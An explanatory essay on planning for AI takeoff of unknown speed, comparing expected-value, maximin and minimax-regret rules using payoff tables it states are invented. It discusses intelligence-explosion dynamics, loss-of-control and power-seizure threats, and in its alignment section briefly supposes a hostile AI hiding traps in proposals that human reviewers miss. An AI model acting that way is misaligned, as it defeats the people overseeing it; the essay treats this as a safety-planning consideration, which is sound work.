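# Worst-case planning and expected-value planning when the speed of AI takeoff is unknown

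## The decision: what to prepare for when takeoff speed is unknown

An AI *takeoff* is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it in almost all areas. Nobody knows how long it will take. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord distinguished fast takeoffs, which would last months, weeks or days, from slow ones, which would last years or decades. Preparations that help in one case may do little in the other, and many have to start before anyone can tell which case is coming.

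### Takeoff speed and timelines

*Timelines* concern how long it will be until a given level of AI arrives, which is a separate unknown from takeoff speed. Forecasters have to say which level they mean. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists half a dozen milestones that different people use, including an AI system with particular capabilities, an effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Takeoff speed concerns how quickly AI advances after it reaches roughly human level. Human-level AI could come soon or late, and in either case further advances could be sudden or gradual.

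The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects takeoff to be soon and sudden. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose its human researchers than its automated ones. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, which would leave only months between the two. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports an estimate from the same group that starts from an earlier milestone, an automated coder, and gives 1.5 years from there to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That estimate assumes a lab working at full speed, with its usual allocation of computing power and no regulation. Eighteen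 months doesn't fit neatly into either "months" or "years", and much of the disagreement about takeoff comes from people choosing different start and end points.

According to *Not all short timelines are created equal*, many people who worry little about existential risk expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) very soon, but expect it to take a very long time to transform the real world. People at OpenAI once hoped for this combination of short timelines and slow takeoff, as well as forecasting it. OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* called a gradual transition better than a sudden one. A passage from the statement, reproduced in the forum discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, says that many at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest of the four combinations of short or long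 timelines and slow or fast takeoff.

*Foom & Doom 1* describes how takeoff could be late and sudden. It argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has yet discovered, and that a far more powerful and efficient kind of AI will emerge abruptly once somebody does. It takes the human brain as proof that such a thing can exist. If the discovery takes until the 2050s, there will be very little warning despite the long wait.

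The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to come late and gradually. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on a paper and book project with Sayash Kapoor, he says they will unfold "over decades". He sees diffusion as the bottleneck, because people have to learn new skills and change how they work. A passage that O'Reilly quotes adds that AI able to improve itself, if it arrived, would not be an exception.

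These four views do not all measure the same thing. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* distinguishes how fast AI's capabilities grow from how fast its impact on a given domain grows, since impact depends much more on decisions about deployment. An AI that could readily do a fifth of all economic tasks may exist for years before employers let it do them. Narayanan's decades refer to impact, so they are compatible in principle with a takeoff in capabilities that lasts a few months. The definition of takeoff refers to capabilities. "Sudden" describes only how long takeoff lasts, so progress without jumps could still complete it in under a year if it were steep enough.

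Speed and timing are also not quite independent. *Gradual take off implies shorter timelines* argues that in a gradual takeoff AI becomes very useful before it reaches the threshold for explosive growth, so the changes begin earlier. OpenAI's 2023 statement said that timing also affects speed, because if AI came soon, there would be fewer spare chips for it to use and it would take off more slowly.

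### Why takeoff might be sudden

The main reason to expect a sudden takeoff is that AI can do AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems that get better at research add to the research workforce, which then builds better systems. The result would be an *intelligence explosion*, in which years of advances happen in months or less. Software makes the loop fast because a company can put an improved system to work almost at once, whereas new chips require factories and take years. If AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands.

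Chan and colleagues also name four frictions. Ideas get harder to find, so each further advance takes more research. Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and neither grows just because the number of automated researchers does. Some tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest. Finally, some steps take time, such as a large training run, which can last three months or more. The standard measure of the first friction is the returns to research effort, written *r*. If *r* is above 1, each round of improvement adds research labour faster than the problems get harder, and progress accelerates for as long as that lasts, but it fades if *r* is below 1. On the last friction, Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the time each round takes matters as much as the size of its gain. If that time is fixed, progress can still become very fast, but it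 cannot go to infinity at a definite date, however quickly the improvements grow. A period of faster-than-exponential progress would probably end when nobody could shorten the rounds any further.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a disagreement over whether the loop has begun. Some observers see its early stages in today's AI-assisted research, while others see something closer to the arrival of spreadsheets or modern programming languages.

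### What the planner divides

Money, trained people and political attention are all scarce, and the decision is how to divide them between two kinds of preparation.

One kind of preparation is for a sudden takeoff. It includes emergency plans for loss of control over AI, shocks to the labour market and geopolitical crises. Chan and colleagues want governments to write these plans in advance, since an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. It also includes safety research that can produce quick results on systems much like today's. Training methods and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would need to be kept from rivals, as Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher if an American company trained one soon. Finally, safety-minded staff or the embedded auditors proposed by Chan and colleagues would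 hold posts inside AI companies, so that they are present when a decision has to be made within days.

The other kind, such as building institutions, new research fields and treaties, pays off over years. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by Ord, lists such work, including founding an organisation, training students and writing a book, which takes about five years from plan to real influence. One of Ord's examples is the field of AI governance. Ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to explain the idea to people, including Ord, who did not know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments seek them out.

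The two kinds overlap. Chan and colleagues point out that governments may need years to put legal, institutional or physical safeguards in place, and that anyone who waits for extremely capable AI before starting will finish too late. Some preparations for a sudden takeoff are therefore slow to build. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate would be no use in a sudden takeoff in 2027, but could be in force well before one in 2040. A takeoff has to be soon as well as sudden to defeat slow measures, and people arguing about speed often assume it will be soon without saying so.

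A planner can prepare for more than one scenario. Mowshowitz rejects plans that need more time than 2027 may allow, as well as plans that stake everything on 2027 and have no fallback if events take longer. The research organisation RAND has proposed a similar strategy for the United States. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises it as spending money now to keep the country's options open, because so much about the next phase of takeoff is unknown. Individuals can still specialise within a mixed plan. Wiblin, summarising an interview with Ord, reports a preference for having different people work to different time horizons, so that the portfolio as a whole is balanced.

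### Three rules for choosing

Decision theorists have several rules for choosing a plan when the outcome depends on something unknown. Three matter most for takeoff.

The *expected value* of a plan is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An expected-value planner picks the plan with the highest total.

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the plan whose worst outcome is least bad.

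A plan's *regret* in a given scenario is how much worse it does than the best available plan would have done. *Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the plan whose largest regret in any scenario is smallest.

Of the three rules, only expected value needs probabilities, so a distinction that economists associate with Frank Knight keeps coming up in this debate. Under *risk*, the chooser knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as at a roulette table. Under *Knightian uncertainty*, the chooser knows the outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. In a middle case, *bounded uncertainty*, the chooser knows only that a probability lies within a range, say between 10 and 50%. People disagree about which of these descriptions fits takeoff speed.

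### A worked example

Suppose a planner can choose from three plans, one for each kind of takeoff and one that mixes the other two. The payoff is the percent chance that the transition to advanced AI goes well.

| Plan | If takeoff is sudden | If takeoff is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden-takeoff plan | 30 | 50 |
| Gradual-takeoff plan | 10 | 90 |
| Mixed plan | 25 | 80 |

The numbers are pure invention. Nobody has measured anything of the kind, and their only use is to show how the rules work.

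The pattern in the figures does follow common assumptions. Every plan does better if takeoff is gradual, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord give reasons why it would. Safety researchers would know much better what sort of system they faced, which could make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society, and the total amount of safety work might grow, perhaps hundreds of times over. The sudden-takeoff plan gains less from the extra time because it doesn't build the slower institutions. The mixed plan comes fairly close to the best figure in each column, on the assumption that the first money spent on either kind of measure does the most good. Someone who thinks half-built institutions are useless would put lower figures in that row.

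A single percentage for "goes well" hides how many separate challenges it covers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) object to treating the outcome as all or nothing and dependent only on whether AI does what its makers intend. Their list of challenges also includes a seizure of power by whoever controls the AI, new weapons, and the rights of digital beings. The table also assumes that the plan cannot change the speed of takeoff, although Cotton-Barratt and Ord warn that strategic choices may themselves make a sudden takeoff more or less likely.

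With these figures, expected value, maximin and minimax regret can lead to three different plans. The expected-value plan depends on how probable the planner thinks a sudden takeoff is, while the other two depend only on the payoffs. People who agree on every number in the table can therefore still disagree about what to do.

### What kinds of evidence bear on the choice

Planners can use formal theory to work out what each rule implies and which assumptions they have to accept to follow it, but the payoffs and the odds have to come from elsewhere.

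Forecasts, measurements and surveys of opinion can raise or lower the estimated probability of a fast takeoff. The most discussed recent figure is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice the historical rate. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is an example of a survey. It is harder to say whether such evidence can justify a definite number for an event with no precedent.

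Race models, which describe mathematically how rivals compete to build a technology first, can be used to test the assumption that the plan doesn't affect the speed of takeoff. They can show under what conditions preparing for the worst case would make it more likely. Historical cases can show whether something similar has happened with other technologies.

Survey experiments can test whether people shown a catastrophic scenario become less concerned about more ordinary harms than people shown a milder one. The results are good evidence about the participants, but weaker evidence about the ministers or laboratory directors who do the preparing, because they have advisers, budgets and months to think.

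Exercises and expert panels stress-test a plan. Chan and colleagues want governments to run war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. Such a game could show that nobody has the authority to halt a training run, or that an emergency plan needs three weeks when the scenario allows four days. The people who write the scenario also choose its speed, so a plan's failure in the game is no evidence that takeoff will be that fast.

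## Formal theory: maximin and the precautionary principle

Under maximin, the best choice in the payoff table is the sudden-takeoff plan. That plan's worst-case chance of success is 30%, compared with 25% for the mixed plan and 10% for the gradual-takeoff plan.

All three figures come from the sudden-takeoff column, so the maximin planner behaves exactly like an expected-value planner who is certain that takeoff will be sudden. The figures for a gradual takeoff make no difference as long as they stay above those for a sudden one. Even if the mixed plan guaranteed success in a gradual takeoff, a maximin planner would reject it for a plan whose chance of success in a sudden takeoff was five percentage points higher.

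### Where the rule comes from

The mathematician Abraham Wald brought the rule into statistics. He thought of a statistician as someone who has to act without knowing which probability distribution produced the data, and who pays for mistakes. The biography of Wald at MacTutor, an archive on the history of mathematics, credits his first paper on the subject with the principle of minimising the maximum risk, where risk means expected loss. Minimising the largest loss comes to the same thing as maximising the smallest payoff. (Minimising the largest regret does not.)

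Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, used the theory of two-player zero-sum games to show that solutions of this kind exist under fairly weak conditions. Caution makes sense in such a game because one player's gain is the other's loss, so a competent opponent will look for the move that hurts most. No opponent chooses the speed of AI takeoff to hurt the planner. Wald gave a more modest reason for using the rule outside games. In a passage quoted in Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, he thought it generally reasonable when prior probabilities do not exist or the experimenter does not know them.

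In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) gave maximin its best-known philosophical defence. He asked which principles of justice people would choose for their society if they knew nothing about their own place in it, and he compared their choice to that of someone whose enemy will assign their place. The comparison only describes how cautious they should be. They do not believe the enemy exists, since they should not reason from false premises.

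Rawls thought maximin unsuitable as a general guide to choice under uncertainty. In one of his examples, the choice is between a gamble that pays either 0 or *n* and a safer option that pays either 1/*n* or 1. Maximin always selects the safer option because its worst outcome is better. That may be sensible if *n* is 2, but if *n* is a million, it means giving up a chance at a million to guarantee at least a millionth.

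Rawls named three features of a situation that make maximin plausible: the chooser has no reliable probabilities; the chooser cares very little, if at all, about gains above the guaranteed minimum; and the rejected options have outcomes the chooser could hardly accept. He said these features work best in combination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he later gave the lack of probabilities only a minor role and rested the argument on the other two.

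The encyclopedia entry also stresses that people in Rawls's thought experiment make a single, irreversible choice, whereas maximin is a poor rule for anyone who can recoup a loss and choose again. Takeoff is a mixed case because humanity will probably go through it only once, but a planner can move money between preparations every year until it starts.

### Gardiner's precautionary principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's conditions into a version of the *precautionary principle*, the family of rules that justify acting against a grave threat before anyone has established its probability. He starts with a choice between two options, where the first brings either $100 or a bullet and the second brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds has good reason to choose the second, but might well choose the first if they knew that the bullet had one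 chance in ten million.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives buying insurance as Gardiner's everyday example and climate change as one of his main public ones. Nobody can confidently predict the size and timing of the costs of climate change, which could be catastrophic, and Gardiner considers the price of stabilising emissions manageable by comparison. He thinks that people who argue about climate precautions disagree mostly over whether the principle's conditions hold, and much less over the principle itself. Some philosophers doubt that the principle captures what people mean by precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation match our intuitions about caution better.

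Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic. Maximin needs this requirement because planners can always imagine something worse. Suppose someone adds a third column to the payoff table for a takeoff that lasts one night, in which every plan has a 1% chance of success. Every plan now has the same worst outcome, so a maximin planner cannot choose between them. Hopster, a philosopher of technology, lists several names for the requirement, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". On one account in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a threat meets the requirement if there are scientific arguments for it, based, for instance, on precedent, analogy or coherence with what we already know. Planners can ask for such arguments without estimating the threat's probability.

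### Does sudden takeoff meet the conditions?

A takeoff lasting months is realistic in Gardiner's sense, since Chan and colleagues describe a specific mechanism for it and serious forecasters expect it. A takeoff lasting days is harder to defend as realistic, because a single large training run can take longer than that.

The rejected plans do have outcomes that one can hardly accept. If takeoff is sudden, the gradual-takeoff plan leaves a 90% chance that things go badly. But the plan maximin recommends leaves a 70% chance of the same thing. Rawls and Gardiner had in mind a choice in which the cautious option secures a tolerable minimum, as the slap on the wrist does. No row of the table has such a minimum.

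The condition that there is little to gain above the minimum fails, because in a gradual takeoff the sudden-takeoff plan succeeds half the time and the gradual-takeoff plan nine times in ten, a difference that matters to any planner. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition more leniently, to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. His reading would help if the choice were between safety and money, but choosing the sudden-takeoff plan also gives up safety, because it raises the chance of catastrophe in a gradual takeoff.

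Whether there are reliable probabilities is in dispute. Forecasters publish numbers for takeoff speed, and sceptics think there is nothing to base them on.

Maximin is easier to justify when the decision is whether to build AI far beyond human ability at all. Not building it would keep the world roughly as it is, which many people would accept as a guaranteed minimum. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discusses this decision and argues that uncertainty does not excuse policymakers from taking precautions against the worst outcomes before it is too late (CNAS, 2025). But people who expect AI to bring large gains in health and income would deny that there is little to gain beyond that minimum.

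### Objections to maximin, and when it is reasonable

The mildest objection is that Rawls's conditions make the rule trivial. If removing a possible catastrophe costs a dollar, everybody should pay it, and nobody needs a theory to see that. Real precautions require large sacrifices. Cutting emissions as fast as possible would raise energy prices and push people into poverty, and removing all risk of a pandemic might mean staying at home indefinitely. To apply maximin to such cases, a defender has to drop the condition that there is little to gain, and then needs a new argument for following the rule when it means giving up a lot.

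Economists also complained that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion. Richard Musgrave made this point against Rawls in 1974, arguing that even with a great deal at stake, people may accept a slightly lower floor for a chance of much larger gains. Suppose one option almost certainly brings great wealth but carries a one-in-a-million chance of something terrible, while another guarantees something only just short of terrible. A maximin chooser would take the second. Defenders of maximin reply that the example supplies probabilities, and maximin is a rule for people who have none. Someone who cannot tell whether the terrible outcome has one chance in a million or nine in ten can avoid it without being infinitely risk-averse. This reply is weaker if the chooser knows something about the odds. Under maximin, someone who knows that a catastrophe has a probability between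 0.02% and 0.05% would still have to give up almost anything to prevent it.

Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction. Following the statistician Leonard Savage, he held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices imply one. But the implied probability describes the chooser rather than the event. An observer could also infer a probability of being hit from the choices of a dog that avoids a road, but would learn nothing about the traffic from it. The social theorist Jon Elster pointed out that a political scientist could be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would consider acting on it.

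Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, argued that Rawls's choosers should maximise expected utility and, lacking information, treat every possibility as equally likely. On that assumption, the mixed plan has the highest expected value, at 52.5, against 50 for the gradual-takeoff plan and 40 for the sudden-takeoff plan. But the ranking depends on how the planner divides up the possibilities. If takeoffs of years and takeoffs of decades count separately, with the same payoffs, a sudden takeoff becomes one possibility in three. The gradual-takeoff plan then has the highest expected value, at 63.3 against 61.7 for the mixed plan, even though the planner has no new information.

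The strongest objection is that Knightian uncertainty exists but is rare. Regulators can usually find frequencies, or at least agree that a probability lies between, say, 1 and 5%. This seems right for most regulation. There may still be a few exceptions, and new technologies are among the likelier ones because there is no record of similar events to count. People's estimates of the probability that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years range from a few per cent to well over half, and it is hard to say what evidence would settle the matter.

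Maximin is therefore a rule for special circumstances, much as Rawls thought. It is most reasonable when one plan's worst outcome is far worse than the other's, the plans offer similar gains, and the cautious choice does not give up a great deal. A planner can check these conditions without probabilities, but needs rough estimates of how good or bad the outcomes are, whereas maximin itself needs only a ranking from best to worst. In the payoff table, switching from the mixed plan to the sudden-takeoff plan improves the worst outcome by five points but loses 30 points in a gradual takeoff. On that comparison, the case for maximin is poor, whatever one thinks about probabilities.

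Maximin has a further problem when a society faces more than one danger. A society might face ten possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities, and ten other hazards that are very bad but not catastrophic, with known probabilities of up to 90%. Each is expensive to prevent. A society that follows maximin starts with the catastrophes, and after paying to prevent even one, it may have nothing left to prevent a hazard with a 90% probability. If there are a thousand possible catastrophes, it could impoverish itself long before it has prevented them all. AI alone could lead to many kinds of catastrophe, through new weapons, loss of control or seizures of power, and a government also has to consider pandemics and nuclear war.

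### Which takeoff is the worst case?

Maximin requires a ranking of outcomes, so people who rank them differently can apply it and choose different plans. The payoff table assumes that every plan does better if takeoff is gradual. Many people who write about takeoff agree, but there are serious arguments against this assumption.

A gradual takeoff would give people time to get used to the danger. Each year that AI becomes more capable without a catastrophe makes the warnings sound more alarmist, though the dangerous threshold may lie ahead. Sudden dangers with a clear threshold have sometimes received more careful attention. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether it could set the atmosphere on fire, and others later checked whether CERN's collider could cause a disaster. Nobody makes a comparable check before each small improvement in a familiar technology. Yet small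 risks add up. A hundred steps, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, have a combined chance of about 63%.

By the time AI became dangerous, society might also depend on it too heavily to switch it off. Widespread unemployment could have destabilised governments, and today's institutions might be useless in the world AI had created. A longer takeoff also leaves room for more AI projects, so a single well-behaved system would not guarantee safety. It might not try to stop other people from building a dangerous one, and its own developers might keep changing its goals. Finally, if a gradual takeoff begins earlier, as *Gradual take off implies shorter timelines* argued, there is less time to prepare before it starts.

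The arguments for the usual view are still better, in part because they apply to the same mechanisms. Engineers who move in small steps can study each system before building the next, and they are more likely to recognise a problem that resembles one they have seen. Outsiders also have time to notice a reckless project and restrain it, while the outcome of a sudden takeoff depends heavily on whichever team gets there first. But these advantages depend on people using the time, and a gradual takeoff handled badly could easily turn out worse than a sudden one handled well. Governments have a mixed record of controlling dangerous technologies.

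This disagreement can change which plan has the best worst outcome. Suppose a pessimist about gradual takeoff divides every figure in the gradual-takeoff column by five, which gives 10 for the sudden-takeoff plan, 18 for the gradual-takeoff plan and 16 for the mixed plan. The sudden-takeoff and gradual-takeoff plans then both have a worst outcome of 10, so the mixed plan is best, with a worst outcome of 16. If the pessimist divides by ten instead, the gradual-takeoff plan is best, with a worst outcome of 9, compared with 8 for the mixed plan and 5 for the sudden-takeoff plan. "Prepare for the worst" therefore supports preparing for sudden takeoff only when people already agree that sudden takeoff is the worst case.

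Planners can also get different answers if they divide the decision among themselves. Suppose the defence, health and labour ministries each prepare for their own worst case, and all three count on the same few hundred AI specialists in an emergency. Each plan is cautious on its own, but the combined plan is not, because all three ministries could need the specialists at once.

### Between maximin and expected value

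Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out a rule for bounded uncertainty, where the planner knows only a range for the probability. They began with an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People who can win $100 by naming the colour of a ball drawn from an urn do not mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability of drawing black from the second urn can explain these preferences. Someone who prefers the first urn when betting on black must think black has less than an even chance in the second. The same person also prefers the first urn when betting on red, so they must think the same about red, but the two chances have to add up to one.

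Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people consider a whole set of probabilities for the second urn and judge each bet by the least favourable. If *p* is the probability of a sudden takeoff, then the value of a plan is

minimum over all *p* in the range of [*p* × payoff if sudden + (1 − *p*) × payoff if gradual],

and the planner picks the plan with the highest value. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as if by this rule. Most of the axioms are standard ones, such as consistency between choices. The distinctive one is *uncertainty aversion*: if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either, because the mixture may protect against not knowing the odds.

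The table gives each plan's expected value at three probabilities of a sudden takeoff. Every plan does worse in a sudden takeoff, so the least favourable probability is the highest in the range.

| Plan | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden-takeoff plan | 48 | 44 | 40 |
| Gradual-takeoff plan | 82 | 66 | 50 |
| Mixed plan | 74.5 | 63.5 | 52.5 |

If the probability of a sudden takeoff lies between 10 and 50%, the planner uses the figures in the last column and picks the mixed plan, which scores 52.5, against 50 for the gradual-takeoff plan and 40 for the sudden-takeoff plan. If it lies between 10 and 30%, the planner picks the gradual-takeoff plan, which scores 66, against 63.5 for the mixed plan and 44 for the sudden-takeoff plan. The choice depends only on the top of the range, so two people who disagree only about the bottom will pick the same plan. They will pick the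 sudden-takeoff plan only if the top is above about 86%. With no limits on the probability, the range runs from 0 to 100% and the rule becomes maximin.

One of these two choices is easier to dispute than the other. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if only its lowest expected utility is at least as high. With a range of 10 to 30%, the gradual-takeoff plan has the higher expected utility at every probability, so anyone who accepts the range and the payoffs should accept the plan. With a range of 10 to 50%, the mixed plan has the higher expected utility only above 40%. Someone who thinks the true figure is probably near 20% could fairly object that the choice depends on a remote possibility.

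Planners also can't use the theorem to find the range. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set of probabilities from a person's preferences, so a timid planner and a bold one can read the same forecasts and satisfy the axioms with different sets. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) favours risk-avoidance over a dislike of unknown probabilities as the foundation for such arguments. Someone who is risk-avoidant in this sense gives bad outcomes extra weight even when the odds are known, but need not ignore the good ones. That fits Rawls's later view that ignorance of the probabilities was a minor part of his case.

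### "Assume the worst" as policy advice

The title of *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Chorev and Predd (2025) of RAND, suggests maximin planning. They argue from past surprises. The attacks of September 11, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned a president's foreign policy. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the most challenging forms the events might take. Since nobody can know exactly how AI will develop, Chorev and Predd want national security leaders to be ready to adapt their plans to crises that could arrive within the decade.

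Chorev and Predd's position is much weaker than maximin. A maximin planner would accept much worse outcomes in every other scenario to improve the worst one. Chorev and Predd ask for readiness to change course and for practical steps that reduce risks while making the United States more competitive. An expected-value planner could agree to all of this because governments have neglected severe scenarios and some early steps take little effort or money. They also say that measures which look unnecessary today will seem self-evident in hindsight, which is closer to an appeal to regret.

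Their historical cases support contingency planning better than they support assuming the worst. In all three, a severe possibility came true. To judge a policy of always preparing for such possibilities, we would also need to count the crises that never came and estimate what preparing for them would have cost.

### Worst-case assumptions in technical alignment work

Researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, also often assume the worst case for several reasons, most of them unrelated to maximin.

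One reason to plan for the worst case is that something may be working against the planners. If ten people search a hostile AI's proposals for hidden traps, they can't rely on most possible proposals being harmless, because the AI will look for a trap that all ten miss. Wald's games describe this situation. Another argument is that training could easily produce a bad system because most of the systems it might produce are bad. Here nothing is searching for the worst system, so the proportion of bad ones matters. If half the possible systems were safe, training would have about an even chance of producing a safe one.

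Other researchers assume the worst for convenience. A cryptographer designs a code as though someone were reading every message, without believing it, because a code that is secure under that assumption will also work in easier conditions. Alignment researchers do the same when they design a training method assuming they will have no tools for looking inside the model. The drawback is that a problem with a good solution under realistic assumptions may have none under the harshest ones.

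Safety teams also try to rule out many individually unlikely failures, such as a terrorist joining the staff who label the training data, because a hundred such failures may together be a serious danger. Some people lean towards pessimism because plans usually go worse than planners expect.

For takeoff, the most relevant consideration is where effort does the most good. Suppose the chance of success follows a logistic curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as alignment research advances. A little extra progress then raises the chance of success about 25 times as much when that chance is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. Researchers who think success is likely should therefore work on scenarios that are worse than they expect, because their help is hardly needed in the expected ones. Researchers who think failure is likely should instead work on scenarios that are better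 than they expect. If a sudden takeoff is close to hopeless, this is a reason to put less effort into it, whereas a maximin planner would keep working on it for any improvement, however small.

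## Formal theory: minimax regret

Leonard Savage developed minimax regret as a variant of Wald's rule. It also guards against a worst case, but the worst case is the largest regret instead of the lowest payoff. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) called regret "loss" because he found the word "regret" too emotional and thought it wrongly implied that people always find out what they have missed.

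In the payoff table, the best figure is 30 if takeoff is sudden and 90 if it is gradual, which gives these regrets:

| Plan | Regret if sudden | Regret if gradual | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden-takeoff plan | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Gradual-takeoff plan | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Mixed plan | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Minimax regret selects the mixed plan because, whichever takeoff comes, it will do at most ten percentage points worse than the best plan for that case. Savage imagined a planner defending such a choice to a well-informed adviser who prefers another plan. The planner can admit that the adviser may be right, but point out that the chosen plan can lose at most 10 points while the alternatives could lose 20 or 40. Savage found this argument persuasive only when the chosen plan's maximum loss is small compared with what the other serious options could lose. He already called minimax regret a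 rule of thumb in the first edition of his book in 1954, and in the preface to the 1972 edition he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

### Why the rule tends to favour compromises

A plan designed for one scenario has no regret there, but may have high regret in the other. Moving some money to preparations for the other scenario reduces the larger regret and increases the smaller one, so the largest regret usually falls until the two are about equal. This depends on the table's assumption about half-measures. If half-built institutions were useless, the mixed plan might score only 15 in a sudden takeoff and 60 in a gradual one. Its largest regret would then be 30, and the planner would choose the gradual-takeoff plan instead.

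Savage also proposed a version for groups whose members want the same thing but disagree about the odds, as a jury might. Each member works out how far each plan falls short of the one they think best, and the group chooses the plan whose largest shortfall for any member is smallest. Suppose one adviser gives a sudden takeoff a probability of 10% and another gives it 50%. The first prefers the gradual-takeoff plan and thinks the mixed plan is 7.5 points worse. The second prefers the mixed plan but thinks the gradual-takeoff plan is only 2.5 points worse. The group therefore chooses the gradual-takeoff plan.

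Savage called this version "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or fifty do. He also saw that members might lie about their probabilities. In the example, the second adviser could get the mixed plan by claiming a probability of 80%.

### A scenario in which no plan helps

A planner might add a third scenario in which takeoff is too sudden for any of the plans to matter and each has, say, a 2% chance of success. The plans then tie under maximin because they have the same worst case. Under minimax regret, the planner still picks the mixed plan, because every plan has zero regret in the new scenario and the largest regrets remain 40, 20 and 10.

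Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, think minimax regret appeals to infrastructure planners partly because a disaster that no plan can do much about no longer determines the choice of plan by itself.

They also compared the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, drawing each cost at random between 0 and 1. Minimising the largest cost, the equivalent of maximin, led to an average cost of 0.343, while minimax regret averaged 0.329. Someone who knew that the scenarios were equally likely and minimised expected cost would have averaged 0.325, so minimax regret achieved about four-fifths of the possible improvement over maximin.

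Savage objected that maximin can make evidence useless. In his example, someone has a ladder that may be defective. A new one costs a little, and a fall would be ten times as bad as that expense. A person who chooses the option with the least bad worst case will throw the ladder away however well it does in tests, because even a good test can be wrong. Under minimax regret the tests can make a difference, because throwing away a sound ladder also produces regret. A planner who expects to learn more about takeoff speed before committing money has the same reason to prefer minimax regret.

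### How a rejected option can change the choice

This example leaves out the third scenario and adds a crash programme, which puts everything into emergency measures. The programme has a 70% chance of success if takeoff is sudden and none if it is gradual. It raises the best chance of success in a sudden takeoff from 30% to 70%, so every other plan's regret in that column rises by 40 percentage points.

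| Plan | Regret if sudden | Regret if gradual | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden-takeoff plan | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Gradual-takeoff plan | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Mixed plan | 45 | 10 | 45 |
| Crash programme | 0 | 90 | 90 |

The planner rejects the crash programme because its largest regret is far above the others. But the planner also switches from the mixed plan to the sudden-takeoff plan, even though the payoffs of those two plans haven't changed. If the planner compared the plans two at a time, the mixed plan would still beat each of the other three. The switch also depends on the exact estimate for the crash programme. If its backers had given it a 60% chance in a sudden takeoff instead of 70%, the mixed plan would have stayed ahead.

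The new choice is also hard to defend in terms of expected value. With the crash programme available, the gradual-takeoff plan has the highest expected value when the probability of a sudden takeoff is below 40%, the mixed plan when it is between 40% and 64%, and the crash programme when it is above 64%. The sudden-takeoff plan does not have the highest expected value at any probability.

Decision theorists say minimax regret violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that adding an option should not change the choice unless the chooser takes the new option. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection early on. Savage illustrated it with a customer who switches from chicken to duck after hearing that the butcher also has geese.

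The problem is more serious when the people who propose options care about the result. An agency that wanted the sudden-takeoff plan could get it by submitting a crash programme that it never expected anyone to approve. Anderson and Zachary prove that if costs have no limits, adding one suitable option can make the rule select any option that is the outright best in at least one scenario. The rule can also give odd results for groups of projects. In one of their examples, a planner following the rule would approve either of two identical projects when considering it alone, but only one when considering both together, even though neither project affects the other's cost.

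Savage replied that nobody claims minimax regret finds the best plan, and that the rule is for people whose probabilities are too vague for them to say which plan is best. He also thought it natural for a group to switch from one option to another when a third becomes available. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well compromise on duck once it learned that goose was available.

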